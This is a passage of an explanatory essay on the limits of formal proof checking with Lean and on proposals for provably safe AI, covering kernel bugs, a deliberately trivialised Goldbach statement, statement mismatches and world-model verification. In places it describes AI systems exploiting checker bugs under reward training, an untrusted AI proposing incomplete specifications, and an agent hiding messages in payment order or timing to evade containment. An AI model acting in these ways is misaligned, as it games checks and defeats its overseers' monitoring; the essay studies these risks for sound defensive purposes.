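The calculation is even less useful when someone searches for a proof until one passes. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of passing, at least one of 10,000 independent attempts will pass about 63 per cent of the time. But once an author has found a bug, luck no longer matters, because the checker will accept the bad proof every time. An author who knows a bug in each of two checkers can try to build a proof that uses both, and the Collatz proof was built this way. Training a model by rewarding it whenever a checker accepts its proof is also a search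 of this kind, even if nobody intends it to find bugs.

Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, doubts that second checkers are worth the trouble, and compares using one to towing a spare car that turns out not to work either. A second checker requires the proof assistant to store the complete proof, which takes a lot of memory. As of 30 July, he knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected an error that a kernel had missed.

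Two days later de Moura reported that nanoda, the second checker, had caught all the additional bugs from the OpenAI search. Paulson might not count these bugs, since they hadn't led anyone to believe a false theorem. But a bug hunter's test cases are the closest we can safely get to studying a real attack, and nanoda would have stopped all of them except the Collatz proof, which needed an outdated copy of nanoda to get through.

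Paulson would rather put less in the kernel. In HOL Light, the kernel has only a few basic rules, and code outside it builds users' more complicated definitions from those rules. A mistake in that code makes a proof fail but cannot make a false theorem pass. Lean and Rocq have rules for such definitions inside the kernel, which is where the bugs he describes were. This is a good argument for small kernels, but by 2026 the Lean library alone had about 2.5 million lines, and moving it to another system would be a huge job. Lean's developers are simplifying its logic instead, and have also tried to prove that a kernel is correct.

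### A kernel with its own proof

Breitner's first idea, which he explained to Claude on 30 July, was a checker that would justify each of its own steps in a simpler system based on set theory. Every accepted proof would then come with a certificate that the checker had checked it correctly. After a few weeks the checker worked for a sizeable part of Lean's mathematical library, but writing the justifications made it too slow for practical use.

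Gonthier avoided writing out every case by proving once that his program's answers could be trusted. Breitner ended up taking the same approach with a checker called con-leche, a kernel written in Lean with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, under what *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) calls heavy supervision by Breitner.

Consistency here means that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory. A model is a way of reading each Lean definition and theorem as a statement about sets, so that all the accepted theorems are true. A contradiction can't be true, so con-leche never accepts a proof of one. The missing check in the Collatz case would have shown up as a step in the consistency proof that nobody could complete.

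A checker that rejected everything would also be consistent, just as a program that always answers "false" would meet Gonthier's guarantee. Con-leche is more useful than that because it accepts all of Lean's mathematical library. It checks the library in about 100 seconds on eight threads and needs fewer processor instructions than the official kernel.

In October 2026 Lean began to ship with four additional kernels: nanoda, lean4lean, con-leche and con-ron. One command now checks a proof with all of them. When Alpöge published the proof of the Riemann hypothesis the following month, people used con-leche to check it.

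The guarantee that con-leche gives depends on several other things being right:

- **The official kernel.** It checked the consistency proof, although it is one of the programs that con-leche is supposed to improve on. The reported kernel bugs needed deliberately constructed input, so Claude's proof is unlikely to have hit one by accident. Anyone who suspects worse can run the proof through nanoda.
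- **The compiler.** The proof is about con-leche as written in Lean, and a compiler bug could produce a machine-code program that behaves differently. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking algorithm. A proof checked by both could exploit a compiler bug only if Lean's compiler and Rust's had matching faults.
- **Set theory.** The proof assumes that the version of set theory used for the model has no contradictions of its own.

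Better programming can't remove the last assumption. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent system with enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency, so any proof that Lean's logic is consistent has to assume something from outside that logic.

Hales also asks whether Lean is reliable. He values mathematics above all for its consistency and its reliability in support of science, and he examines the logic before any program. He finds some reassurance for mathematicians used to set theory in a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner. Werner showed that ordinary set theory can be translated into the kind of logic Lean uses, and that a version of this logic can be translated back into set theory with some additional axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore give a contradiction in the extended set theory. Such a contradiction would matter far more than a bug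 in Lean, and mathematicians have studied those axioms for decades without finding one.

### What engineering can settle

Soundness is already close to a solved problem when the author makes only honest mistakes. Triggering the known kernel bugs required input that nobody would write by accident. The agents that proved Fermat's Last Theorem made many errors, but Lean accepted no false lemma from them.

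Proof authors who search for bugs in the checker are harder to deal with, but the remaining work is still mostly ordinary engineering. Developers can fix a known bug within hours, and a verified kernel rules out a whole class of bugs. The AI models that make attacks easier also help maintainers find bugs. Lean's position improved a good deal between July and October 2026, although the news at the time was mostly about what had gone wrong.

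Proof size is now one of the main practical difficulties. Anthropic's Fermat proof passed nanoda, but only after the team made some small changes for speed. De Moura says the current method of rechecking proofs with outside kernels does not scale to proofs this long. One Lean project already has more than 50 million lines, and some Lean users have proposed libraries of over a billion. The proofs that are hardest for people to read therefore also take the most computation to recheck. De Moura's team is working on more compact file formats and on ways to recheck only the parts that have changed.

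Mathematicians can also tolerate discovering a bug in a checker late. They can fix it and rerun the old proofs, and any theorem whose proof fails goes back to being a conjecture. A company that had released an AI model because a checker accepted a proof about it could rerun the proof too, but people would already have been using the model.

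## Does the checked statement say what people think it says?

A bug-free Lean kernel can establish that a statement has a proof, "but not whether it is the intended statement", as The Lean Language Reference puts it. This limit matters more now that AI models often write both the statement and the proof.

### A trivial version of Goldbach's conjecture

Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes. For example, 20 is 3 + 17. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) wrote a version in Lean that looks right but is trivial to prove.

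He used the way Lean subtracts natural numbers. These have no negatives, so when a subtraction would go below zero, Lean returns zero, and 5 − 8 = 0. The conjecture requires two primes *p* and *q* with *p* + *q* = *n*. Karazoupis in effect required *p* + *q* − *n* = 0, which means the same thing in ordinary arithmetic. With Lean's subtraction, though, it holds whenever *p* + *q* is at most *n*, so the primes 3 and 3 work for every *n*:

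| *n* | 3 + 3 − *n*, ordinary arithmetic | 3 + 3 − *n*, Lean's natural numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | −2 | 0 |
| 20 | −14 | 0 |

The result is a true theorem about Lean's subtraction that has almost nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture. Karazoupis added no axioms and used the standard definition of a prime, and all six kernel checks he ran accepted the proof. Any other correct kernel would have accepted it too, because they all follow the same rule for subtraction. The problem shows up in simple arithmetic, since 3 + 3 is not 20. Karazoupis tried the pair 3 and 3 on 999,998 even numbers, and it had the right sum only for 6.

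He made this mistake on purpose, but people also make it by accident. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of five collections of Lean problems for testing AI models, reports several problems whose meaning changed because of natural-number subtraction. Others had contradictory assumptions. A theorem that begins "suppose *n* is both even and odd" is true whatever comes next, because no number is both.

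*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a collection of open problems in Lean that Google DeepMind maintains. Subtraction has caused several mistranslations there too. Only about 3 per cent of the mistranslations came from misreading Lean's syntax, for example by leaving out brackets. Other causes include using the wrong logical connective and omitting a condition that experts take for granted.

### Four questions about "checked in Lean"

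On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by its models. In a post on Xena the following month, Kevin Buzzard put the share that came with Lean code at around 45 per cent, though he also gives a count of 290, which is 40 per cent. He proposed four questions to ask before believing that such a paper is correct because Lean checked it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, a page on an AI-written website, quotes all four, which are roughly:

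1. Does the Lean statement match the informal one?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove the theorem as stated?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

Computers can do most of the checking for questions 2 to 4. Anthropic's team used a tool called Comparator to match its Fermat proof to a reference file. Comparator also checks that a proof uses only permitted axioms, according to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index. But someone still has to read the reference file to answer question 1. In a discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, one user suggested generating such files automatically. Another replied that doing this from an AI's output seemed "an easy trap", because the check assumes the reference file is right.

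Buzzard wrote that nobody had yet gone through all four questions for many of OpenAI's papers, though he had no reason to think any would fail. For about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code, the code does not state the main theorem. One of these papers claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the code covered the main results, but a reader who knew only that a paper came with Lean code could easily assume it did.

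Understanding the statement can also take a lot of work. Axiom's formal version of the classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions from an AI-generated library, including those of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that don't belong to any infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the best evidence that they are right is that Axiom's system proved the theorem.

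This is good evidence against a mistake that would make the theorem false, such as leaving the largest sporadic group off the list, but it is no evidence against a definition so loose that it includes groups that don't belong, because the weaker theorem would still be provable.

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, writes in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) that he believes claims verified in Lean, but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". That fairly describes accepting any result without having read its formal statement.

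### The Navier–Stokes proof and its Lean version

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that, with a suitable outside force, a smooth flow can *blow up*, or stop being smooth after a finite time. The proof came as a 166-page paper and a Lean version.

John D. Cook's blog post *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026) estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours to formalise a paper of this length, while OpenAI verified the proof in Lean in 17 hours. Few people will repeat such work by hand, so readers need to know how closely the AI's formalisation follows the paper.

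Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, compared the written and Lean versions and described two mismatches in detail. One is in Lemma 8.6, which takes a smooth function *F* and finds another function whose rate of change in a certain direction is *F*. To bound the first *m* derivatives of that function, the written lemma needs bounds on *m* + 4 derivatives of *F*. The closest Lean theorem needs bounds on *m* + 5 to reach the same conclusion, so it is a weaker result.

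The other mismatch is in a bound on the effect of pressure, which helps show that two solutions are the same. The paper's bound depends only on the size of the difference between the two velocities, while the Lean bound also depends on how rapidly that difference varies in space. To prove the bound, the paper cites a published theorem about certain operators, but the Lean proof instead uses a special case that is easier to prove.

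Neither mismatch casts doubt on the blow-up theorem. *F* has derivatives of every order, so the Lean proof can use one more derivative. Each step of the Lean proof follows from earlier steps in Lean, even where the paper's version differs. Bastounis and colleagues agree that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct, and they don't claim that the paper's proof is wrong, but they object to treating the Lean proof as a check on the written one.

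Lean can accept an AI's translation of a proof even when the original proof is wrong. In one simple example, GPT-6 Astra was given a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more. The statement is true, but the proof incorrectly factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)². When asked for a Lean version, the model used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid proof. An AI that has to keep trying until Lean accepts something has no reason to preserve the original argument, and if that argument is wrong, the AI has to replace it.

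This makes no difference to anyone who only wants to know whether blow-up can happen. It matters to a mathematician who wants to use Lemma 8.6 elsewhere but has bounds on only *m* + 4 derivatives, because Lean has not checked that version. It also matters to people who read the paper to learn why the theorem is true.

### What the impossibility result covers

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no AI can always translate mathematics faithfully. In their abstract, they describe the task as harder than any computational problem, but the theorem behind this claim covers a much narrower case.

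Suppose a textbook gives a polynomial equation involving a number *n* and at least nine other unknowns. The author defines *N* as the smallest *n* for which the equation has no solution in natural numbers, sets *r* = 1/(*N* + 1), and remarks that (*r* + 1)² = *r*² + 2*r* + 1. The algebra is trivial, but if the equation has a solution for every *n*, then *N* doesn't exist and the *r* in the remark is undefined.

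Bastounis and colleagues hold that a faithful translator should refuse to translate the remark in that case. They prove that no program can decide correctly for every equation on the list whether *N* exists, even with an oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any given program eventually stops. Harder versions of the definition need ever stronger oracles.

So the result rules out a translator that, for every text in this specially constructed family, either translates faithfully or correctly reports that no faithful translation exists. It doesn't rule out a translator that sometimes answers "I don't know", or a faithful translation of any particular paper. Authors usually show that the objects they define exist, and a translator could also add "if *N* exists" to the theorem, where readers can see the assumption.

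The example does show a real danger. Lean has a standard function that returns the smallest member of a set of natural numbers, or 0 if the set is empty. An AI that used it would get *N* = 0 and *r* = 1, and Lean would accept the theorem. As with subtraction below zero, Lean supplies a default value where ordinary mathematics has none.

### When an AI translates the definitions too

The Navier–Stokes mismatches were in intermediate steps, where the kernel stops a mistranslation from producing a false theorem. But if an AI also translates the definitions and main statements, the kernel gives no such protection.

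In spring 2026, researchers at Meta announced that AI had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into about 500,000 lines of Lean. Hales lists the project among the year's milestones, but Bastounis and colleagues quote Lean users who were far less favourable. The researchers reported that 56 per cent of the target statements in one book had Lean versions, but Jack McCarthy could not find a version without a fatal error and put the accurate share at 0 per cent. Brian Nugent looked at the algebraic geometry and found that the AI had proved only what was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. The researchers did check whether the translations were faithful, but mostly by asking other AI models.

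Researchers are trying to make such checks more reliable. *Improving semantic equivalence in research-level math formalization* (2026) describes a collection of 4,076 differences between Lean projects and their written sources, each tied to a line of code and a sentence. Many such differences are unavoidable, and even the best models often use millions of tokens attempting a word-for-word translation before finding that it is impossible. *LeanReviewBench* (2026) tests how well six models judge whether text and Lean code match, using 197 pairs.

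*What Has Actually Been Proved?* (2026) presents LeanTrail, a tool that tracks which of a paper's claims have Lean proofs. A language model matches the claims to Lean statements, and ordinary software checks the proofs. LeanTrail was correct on about 92 per cent of 98 items that people had labelled. That would save a human reviewer a lot of work, but with eight mistakes in 98, the reviewer is still needed.

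### Bugs outside the proof

In software, a gap between the formal statement and what people want can crash a server or let in an attacker. According to slides by Lean (2026), the organisation behind the proof assistant, an AI converted the compression library zlib from C to Lean and "proved the code correct". One of the main theorems about the new library, lean-zip, was originally that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original data.

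A pair of programs that leave their input unchanged would satisfy this theorem without compressing anything. Lean-zip does compress, and it passed the test suite. But the theorem covers only data that lean-zip itself has compressed, and an attacker can send a file made some other way.

Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip in April 2026, as he describes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. He gave the code to a Claude agent, after removing the theorems and documentation so that it would not give up on code it knew to be verified. Claude ran 16 fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs in the hope of making it fail. In about 19 hours and 105 million runs, they turned up no memory errors in the library's own Lean code, but Gopinathan reports two bugs:

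- **A crash in the archive reader.** This part of lean-zip opens ZIP files, and nobody had proved anything about it. It believed whatever size a file claimed to have. A file of 156 bytes that claimed to hold several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.
- **A memory error in Lean's runtime.** The runtime is C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on. To reserve space for *n* bytes of data, it added 24 to *n*. If *n* was close to 2⁶⁴, the largest range the machine's integers can hold, the sum wrapped round to a small number. The runtime could then reserve 23 bytes and try to read a vastly larger amount of data into them.

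The theorem about compression was still true. Its proof was about Lean functions and assumed that the runtime would execute them correctly.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, had found the same pattern nine years earlier. They examined three systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, in which several computers keep copies of the same data and have to stay consistent. They found 16 bugs:

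| Where | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | It did not require the system to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network duplicated a message |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool could report that an incorrect program had passed |
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | It assumed that a client's whole request would always arrive in one read |

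Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the project and looked specifically for bugs in the verified protocols, the rules that keep the copies consistent. They found none, though mature systems without proofs had many, so the proofs had worked. The parts that did have bugs were usually only a few hundred lines long, so testing them was practical, and the team built tools that could detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

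### Statements that are easy to audit

The four-colour theorem had fewer places for such mistakes to hide. It does not have to read files or wait for messages, and by 1976 mathematicians had agreed for about a century on what it meant. In ordinary language it fits easily on a page. Some formal statements need much more reading than Gonthier's:

| Theorem or conjecture | Lines of definitions behind the formal statement |
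|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Almost none beyond Mathlib |
| Four-colour theorem | About 230, including the real numbers |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 beyond Mathlib |
| Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry | More than 10,000 beyond Mathlib |

The last two figures are from Buzzard's post. A short statement is easier to audit only if the definitions it uses are sound. The Goldbach example was also short, and its fault was in a single minus sign.

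Sharing those definitions helps expose mistakes. Mathlib has more than 100,000 definitions and over 700 contributors, according to Hales, so people who try to prove things with a bad definition are likely to notice the problem. Definitions written for one project aren't tested this way. Even careful translators can disagree, because two books may use the same name for different objects (*FormaTheoria*, 2026). In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues therefore oppose formalising everything as quickly as possible, which they think is likely to do lasting damage.

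A statement should also be stable, because people have to reread it after each change. The meaning of the four-colour theorem has not changed since Gonthier's proof. By June 2026, a limit chosen by the user had replaced the one-gigabyte limit in lean-zip's theorem. A company's definition of a harmful output may change far more often.

Finally, people should be able to test a statement on cases where they already know the answer. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) instructed its AI auditor to look for subtle errors and suggested that it try special cases of the definitions. A tester should include cases that ought to fail. If four regions all border one another, three colours are not enough, so replacing "4" with "3" in Gonthier's theorem should make it false. If someone could prove the three-colour version, the definitions would contain a mistake.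 Similarly, anyone who asked whether 3 and 3 should count as a solution for 20 would have caught the mistake in the Goldbach statement.

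## What would have to be specified before a model's safety could be proved?

Mathematicians agree on what Goldbach's conjecture is, so anyone who translates it into Lean can check the translation against the original. There is no agreed statement of "this AI model is safe" to check a translation against. The common description of AI models as "not formally specified" is only partly true.

### Four things that need a description

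| What needs describing | Does a formal description exist? |
|---|---|
| The network's arithmetic | Yes, in its weights and code |
| The role of each internal part | No, because training sets the weights without recording what they are for |
| The property people want, such as never deceiving or harming anyone | No agreed one |
| The world in which the outputs have effects | Only for limited settings, such as a power grid |

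The arithmetic would also have to be specified, because computers store numbers with limited precision and the order of additions can change the answer. In the common 64-bit format, 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, so (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software-testing library, warns in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that conclusions about a network are irrelevant if they treat its numbers as exact. But fixing the code and the hardware settings also fixes the order of additions, so a proof can take the rounding into account.

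A trained network's arithmetic alone determines every output, so in principle a proof about its outputs doesn't need to describe what the internal parts do. In practice, knowing what they do helps a great deal. Gonthier wrote his reducibility program himself, so he could prove a lemma about each piece and combine the lemmas, whereas nobody knows which lemmas to try for a trained network.

Some properties can't be stated without specifying what role the model's parts play. To deceive someone is, roughly, to try to make them believe something you think is false, so "This model never deceives anyone" is partly a claim about what the model believes. There is no agreed way to determine a model's beliefs from its weights.

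### An agent that makes payments

Suppose a company lets an AI agent pay its suppliers, up to a total of £10,000 a month. The agent is a language model that can make payments only by sending requests to a small, ordinary program, which keeps a running total, *s*, of the month's payments. When a request for an amount *a* arrives, the program pays only if *a* is positive and *s* + *a* is at most 10,000. After paying, it replaces *s* with *s* + *a*.

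It is easy to prove that the total never exceeds the limit. At the start of the month *s* is 0. A refused request leaves *s* unchanged, and an accepted one raises it to a number that the program has just checked is within the limit. So *s* is within the limit after any number of requests.

This proof uses no facts about the language model. It covers every possible series of requests, including those from a model that a criminal has tricked.

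The real program still has to match the description. If it handles two requests at once, both checks might use *s* = 9,900. Two requests for £80 would then pass, bringing the total to £10,060. If the bank's confirmation gets lost, the program might send the payment again, and the supplier would be paid twice. Programmers can state and prove that their own code avoids such mistakes, but they have to assume that the bank's system works as expected. They also have to assume that the agent has no other way to spend money, such as a company card number in an old email.

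Suppose the claim to be proved is that the agent never takes part in fraud. The agent receives an invoice for twenty chairs and pays £400. The chairs may have arrived last week, or a criminal may have copied the supplier's letterhead and there are no chairs. The agent's input and output can be the same in both cases, so no rule about inputs and outputs alone can separate the honest payment from the fraudulent one.

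A formal definition of taking part in fraud would have to cover who sent the invoice, whether they meant to mislead, and what the agent could have found out. What the company can do is choose narrower rules:

| Statement | Provable about the software? | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Total transfers never exceed the limit | Yes | Fraud below the limit |
| Money goes only to accounts on an approved list | Yes | Whether everyone on the list is honest |
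| Every payment matches an order and a delivery record | Yes | Whether the records are true |
| The agent never takes part in fraud | No agreed formal statement | |

The first three rules together don't imply the fourth. An agent that never paid anyone would satisfy the first three and commit no payment fraud, so the company must also require it to pay genuine invoices, and "genuine" is as hard to define as "fraud".

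### World model, specification and verifier

In 2024 a group of seventeen researchers proposed that developers should supply the missing descriptions. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, call for three components:

- A **world model** describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world.
- A **safety specification** describes which effects are acceptable.
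- A **verifier** provides a guarantee, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

They define a guaranteed safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee produced by these components, under three conditions. The specification must encode the risks society is willing to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a proof, a bound on a probability or some comparable assurance. The world model must cover all future effects that matter to the specification, and include too much rather than too little where feasible.

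One form of the guarantee looks like this. Let *W* be the set of all the ways the world might be, according to the model. Then:

For every *w* in *W*, the probability that the system violates the specification in *w* is at most ε.

Here ε is a small number, such as one in a million. This is a universal claim, like the four-colour theorem, but it is only useful if the real world is one of the possibilities in *W*. If it isn't, the theorem is still true but has no bearing on what will happen. A larger *W* is more likely to include the real world, but leaves less that anyone can prove. If *W* includes worlds in which the bank pays ten times the amount requested, even the proof about the payment limit fails.

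Dalrymple and colleagues also accept weaker guarantees. One is an estimate of the probability of harm that gets closer to a correct bound the longer the computer runs. The estimate could still be badly wrong after any given amount of computing.

They want a world model because test results hold only while conditions stay the same. If a driverless car covers a million miles without needing help, they write, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. (This is a little generous, since a car with exactly that failure rate would have a 37 per cent chance of passing the test.) But other drivers may become more aggressive around driverless cars once they are used to them, and then the result no longer applies. A world model can at least make the assumption about other drivers explicit.

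Dalrymple and colleagues do not define harm in their proposal. They say that neither harm nor causation is easy to formalise in general, though they cite theoretical attempts. They suggest using several specifications at once, or a learned distribution over specifications. But if a neural network learns that distribution, people have to trust the network too.

### Proofs from an AI that nobody trusts

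Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, base a safety plan on the fact that a checked proof is valid whoever wrote it, even an AI that is far cleverer than people and has bad motives. They mention that a checker for a system called MetaMath takes only 300 lines of Python.

People could let an untrusted AI write a program and a proof that it meets their requirements. The computer scientist George Necula developed this idea, called *proof-carrying code*, in the 1990s. Tegmark and Omohundro would add hardware that runs only programs with a suitable proof. They would apply the same rule to laboratories, drones and the factories that make AI chips.

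Their argument works for the proof, provided that the checker has no bug like the one behind the false disproof of the Collatz conjecture, but it doesn't work for the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, "assisted by AGI" (artificial general intelligence) to make sure nothing is missing. But people can't check a list of requirements for omissions the way a kernel checks a proof. An AI with bad motives could do more damage by suggesting an incomplete specification than by looking for a bug in a kernel.

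They recommend starting with easier problems than "don't drive humanity extinct", such as computer security. They write that it is quite easy to state formally that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials. However, this statement doesn't rule out access by a thief with a stolen password, because the stolen credentials are valid.

### Extracting a network's knowledge into software

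Tegmark and Omohundro did not expect anyone to verify language models directly, because their inner workings looked "far too messy". In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposes that companies use powerful networks to learn new algorithms, have AI rewrite the algorithms as formally verified software, and deploy only the software. He says that if the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio discovered a better way to fly a rocket to the space station, we would verify a program he wrote rather than put him on board to steer.

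Tegmark conjectures that a more intelligent network can write down a larger share of what it knows as code. People can write down a modest part of what they know, and cats none of it. In the method he calls *vericoding*, a person writes the specification and an AI writes both the program and the proof.

In tests he reports, this worked for 27 per cent of problems in Lean, 44 per cent in the programming language Rust, and 82 per cent in Dafny, a language designed for verification. When the AI was given the program and only had to prove it correct, the success rate had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in a year. These results came before the very large Lean proofs of 2026, so current models can probably do much better.

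Extracting ordinary software from a model would solve the problem of its undescribed internal parts, because programmers can read such software and prove lemmas about its pieces. They would still need a specification and a model of the world. For a rocket they have both, since the mission's destination gives them the specification and the equations of motion give them the model of the world.

Suppose a network has learned to recognise fake invoices, and an AI translates this skill into readable code. Programmers could prove that the code never crashes and that its output doesn't depend on the order of the lines on an invoice, but they couldn't prove that it recognises fakes, because they have no formal definition of a fake.

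Hatfield-Dodds also doesn't expect explicit software to outperform machine learning at what machine learning does best, so companies would keep using networks for those tasks. And he thinks an AI that only answers questions is easy to turn into an agent, because someone can ask it which action would be best, carry out the answer automatically and repeat.

Omohundro replied that people don't need AI with its own goals. He thinks an AI that accepts only formal problems and returns solutions with proofs could solve any problem people want solved just as well. But this is true only of problems that someone can state formally, and no one can yet do that for "Pay our genuine invoices."

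### Can a proof say anything about the physical world?

In 2021 the Perseverance rover landed on Mars using software that engineers had checked with a formal verification tool. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, points out that the tool's guarantee covered only the program's internal workings, not a defective transistor or the physical process of landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for about 20 per cent of the risk, so most of the risk would remain even if the software were perfect.

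Dickson thinks that most of the serious dangers from AI are even harder to model. He argues that scientists would have to simulate a whole human body for years of simulated time to predict precisely what a new virus does to people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

Nora Ammann (2025) argues in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that a guarantee needs a correct model, but not an exact one. If a machine is safe below 50 degrees, the model only has to establish that the temperature stays below 50. A model that allows for everything that can happen, and perhaps more, is a *sound overapproximation*. For viruses, she suggests comparing every protein the virus can make with every protein on the surface of human cells. If no pair could let the virus into a cell,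 it cannot infect anyone. The test would err on the safe side by also rejecting some useful gene therapies.

Safe bounds are a good answer to the demand for a complete simulation, since engineers rely on them all the time. But engineers still need evidence that nothing happens outside the bounds, and in biology that evidence comes from experiments. Hatfield-Dodds thinks microbiology is nowhere near ready for such proofs. A virus that enters cells by a route missing from the model could pass every test.

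In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro says that he and Tegmark never meant that a DNA-making machine should work out which sequences are safe. Their 2023 paper did call for designs that were "provably safe for humans", so the critics' reading was reasonable. He explains that a biosafety board could draw up a list of permitted sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. This is a much easier theorem because people make the difficult judgement about safety beforehand, and the proof only has to show that the machine keeps to their list.

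Ammann also describes a way to avoid proving that a complicated controller is safe for ever. The system has a second, simpler controller that engineers trust. Before each step, a checker confirms only that the simple controller could still bring the system back to safety afterwards. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 40 metres to stop if it brakes at 5 metres per second squared. A neural network can take any action that leaves enough clear road for the simple controller to stop the car.

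This works when the action can be reversed, which a bank transfer can't be once the recipient has withdrawn the money. The company could hold each payment for two days so that a person can cancel it, but that person would still have to notice the fraud.

Dickson's last objection is that even a valid proof may describe a different machine from the one in use. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the company is running the system the proof describes. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie a proof to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. That is hard engineering, but at least engineers can state the goal precisely.

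### Has the problem only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds also objects to the whole approach of combining a world model, a specification and a verifier. He says that instead of solving the problem, "you've just moved it around a bit". Supporters now have to convince him that the world model matches the world. He would prefer them to spend the time working out directly what might go wrong and why.

Moving a problem can still be worthwhile. Gonthier moved one when he connected his hypermaps to ordinary maps, which left people with definitions they could judge. A world model helps in the same way if it is easier to check than the AI system. This may well be true of a power grid model, since engineers have equations for the current and can check them against measurements. But nobody knows how to build such a model of everyone who might read a chatbot's answer.

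Ammann largely agrees. She doesn't think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. She recommends it for electrical grids, supply chains and similar systems that scientists understand well. She also accepts that the weights of large models are intractable. She aims to contain a powerful model and check what it proposes, without proving anything about the model itself.

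Containment also has to deal with hidden messages. Suppose the payments agent can choose the order in which it pays eight invoices. There are 40,320 possible orders, so its choice can carry about 15 bits to an accomplice who sees the payments. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the AI's solution is the only acceptable one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. The company could, for example, require the agent to pay invoices in order of due date, with ties broken alphabetically. Another commenter pointed out that an AI could still signal through how long it takes to answer.

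Hatfield-Dodds replied that supporters talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that the approach is feasible, but about current or near-future AI when they argue that it is important. He called the approach "vaporware", meaning a product that people advertise but never deliver. Another commenter thought this unfair so soon after the 2024 paper. But Hatfield-Dodds is right about the mismatch, because Ammann's list of suitable uses leaves out open-ended conversation, which many people want from a language model.

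Ammann wants a program to watch the running system and switch to a backup when events don't fit the world model, *W*. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea but says, less convincingly, that it would be pointless if one really had a guarantee. The guarantee holds only if the real world is among the possibilities in *W*. No proof about *W* can establish that, so a monitor would still be useful for spotting signs that the model is wrong.

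### What the incompleteness argument rules out

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour, however much computing power it has.

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string *x*, written K(*x*), is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because they have no pattern that would let a much shorter program print them.

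Hasan represents one interaction with an AI system as a string *x*, made up of the input, the output and the policy that the output should follow. P(*x*) means that the output complies with the policy. He proves that, for any sound proof system and any large enough number *n*, the system cannot prove a statement of this form:

P(*x*) and K(*x*) > *n*

Suppose a proof system could prove that some specific string *x* can be printed only by programs longer than *n* = 1,000,000 bits. Then one could write a program that searches all possible proofs until it finds one of such a statement, and prints the *x* in it. This program needs only the rules of the proof system and the number *n*, which might take 10,000 bits. So a program of 10,000 bits would print a string that supposedly needs more than a million, which is a contradiction.

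The proof is correct, but it does not use the policy. Without P(*x*), the argument shows that a proof system cannot establish that particular strings are very complex, a result the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. One can show that an interaction was safe without knowing how complex it was.

Hasan also concludes that no fixed verifier can certify every compliant interaction above some level of complexity, but this does not follow. A record of a million payments of random amounts is extremely complex. If the policy is that the payments must not total more than a given limit, proving that the record complies only requires adding them up. An ordinary proof system can do this for every compliant record.

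Universal verifiers have limits. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet it is easy to prove that a program which counts to ten will stop. Engineers can likewise design a payment program so that it is easy to prove the program stays within its limit, even though no method would work for every program. Hasan himself recommends attaching a proof to each output, which is close to what Tegmark and Omohundro want.

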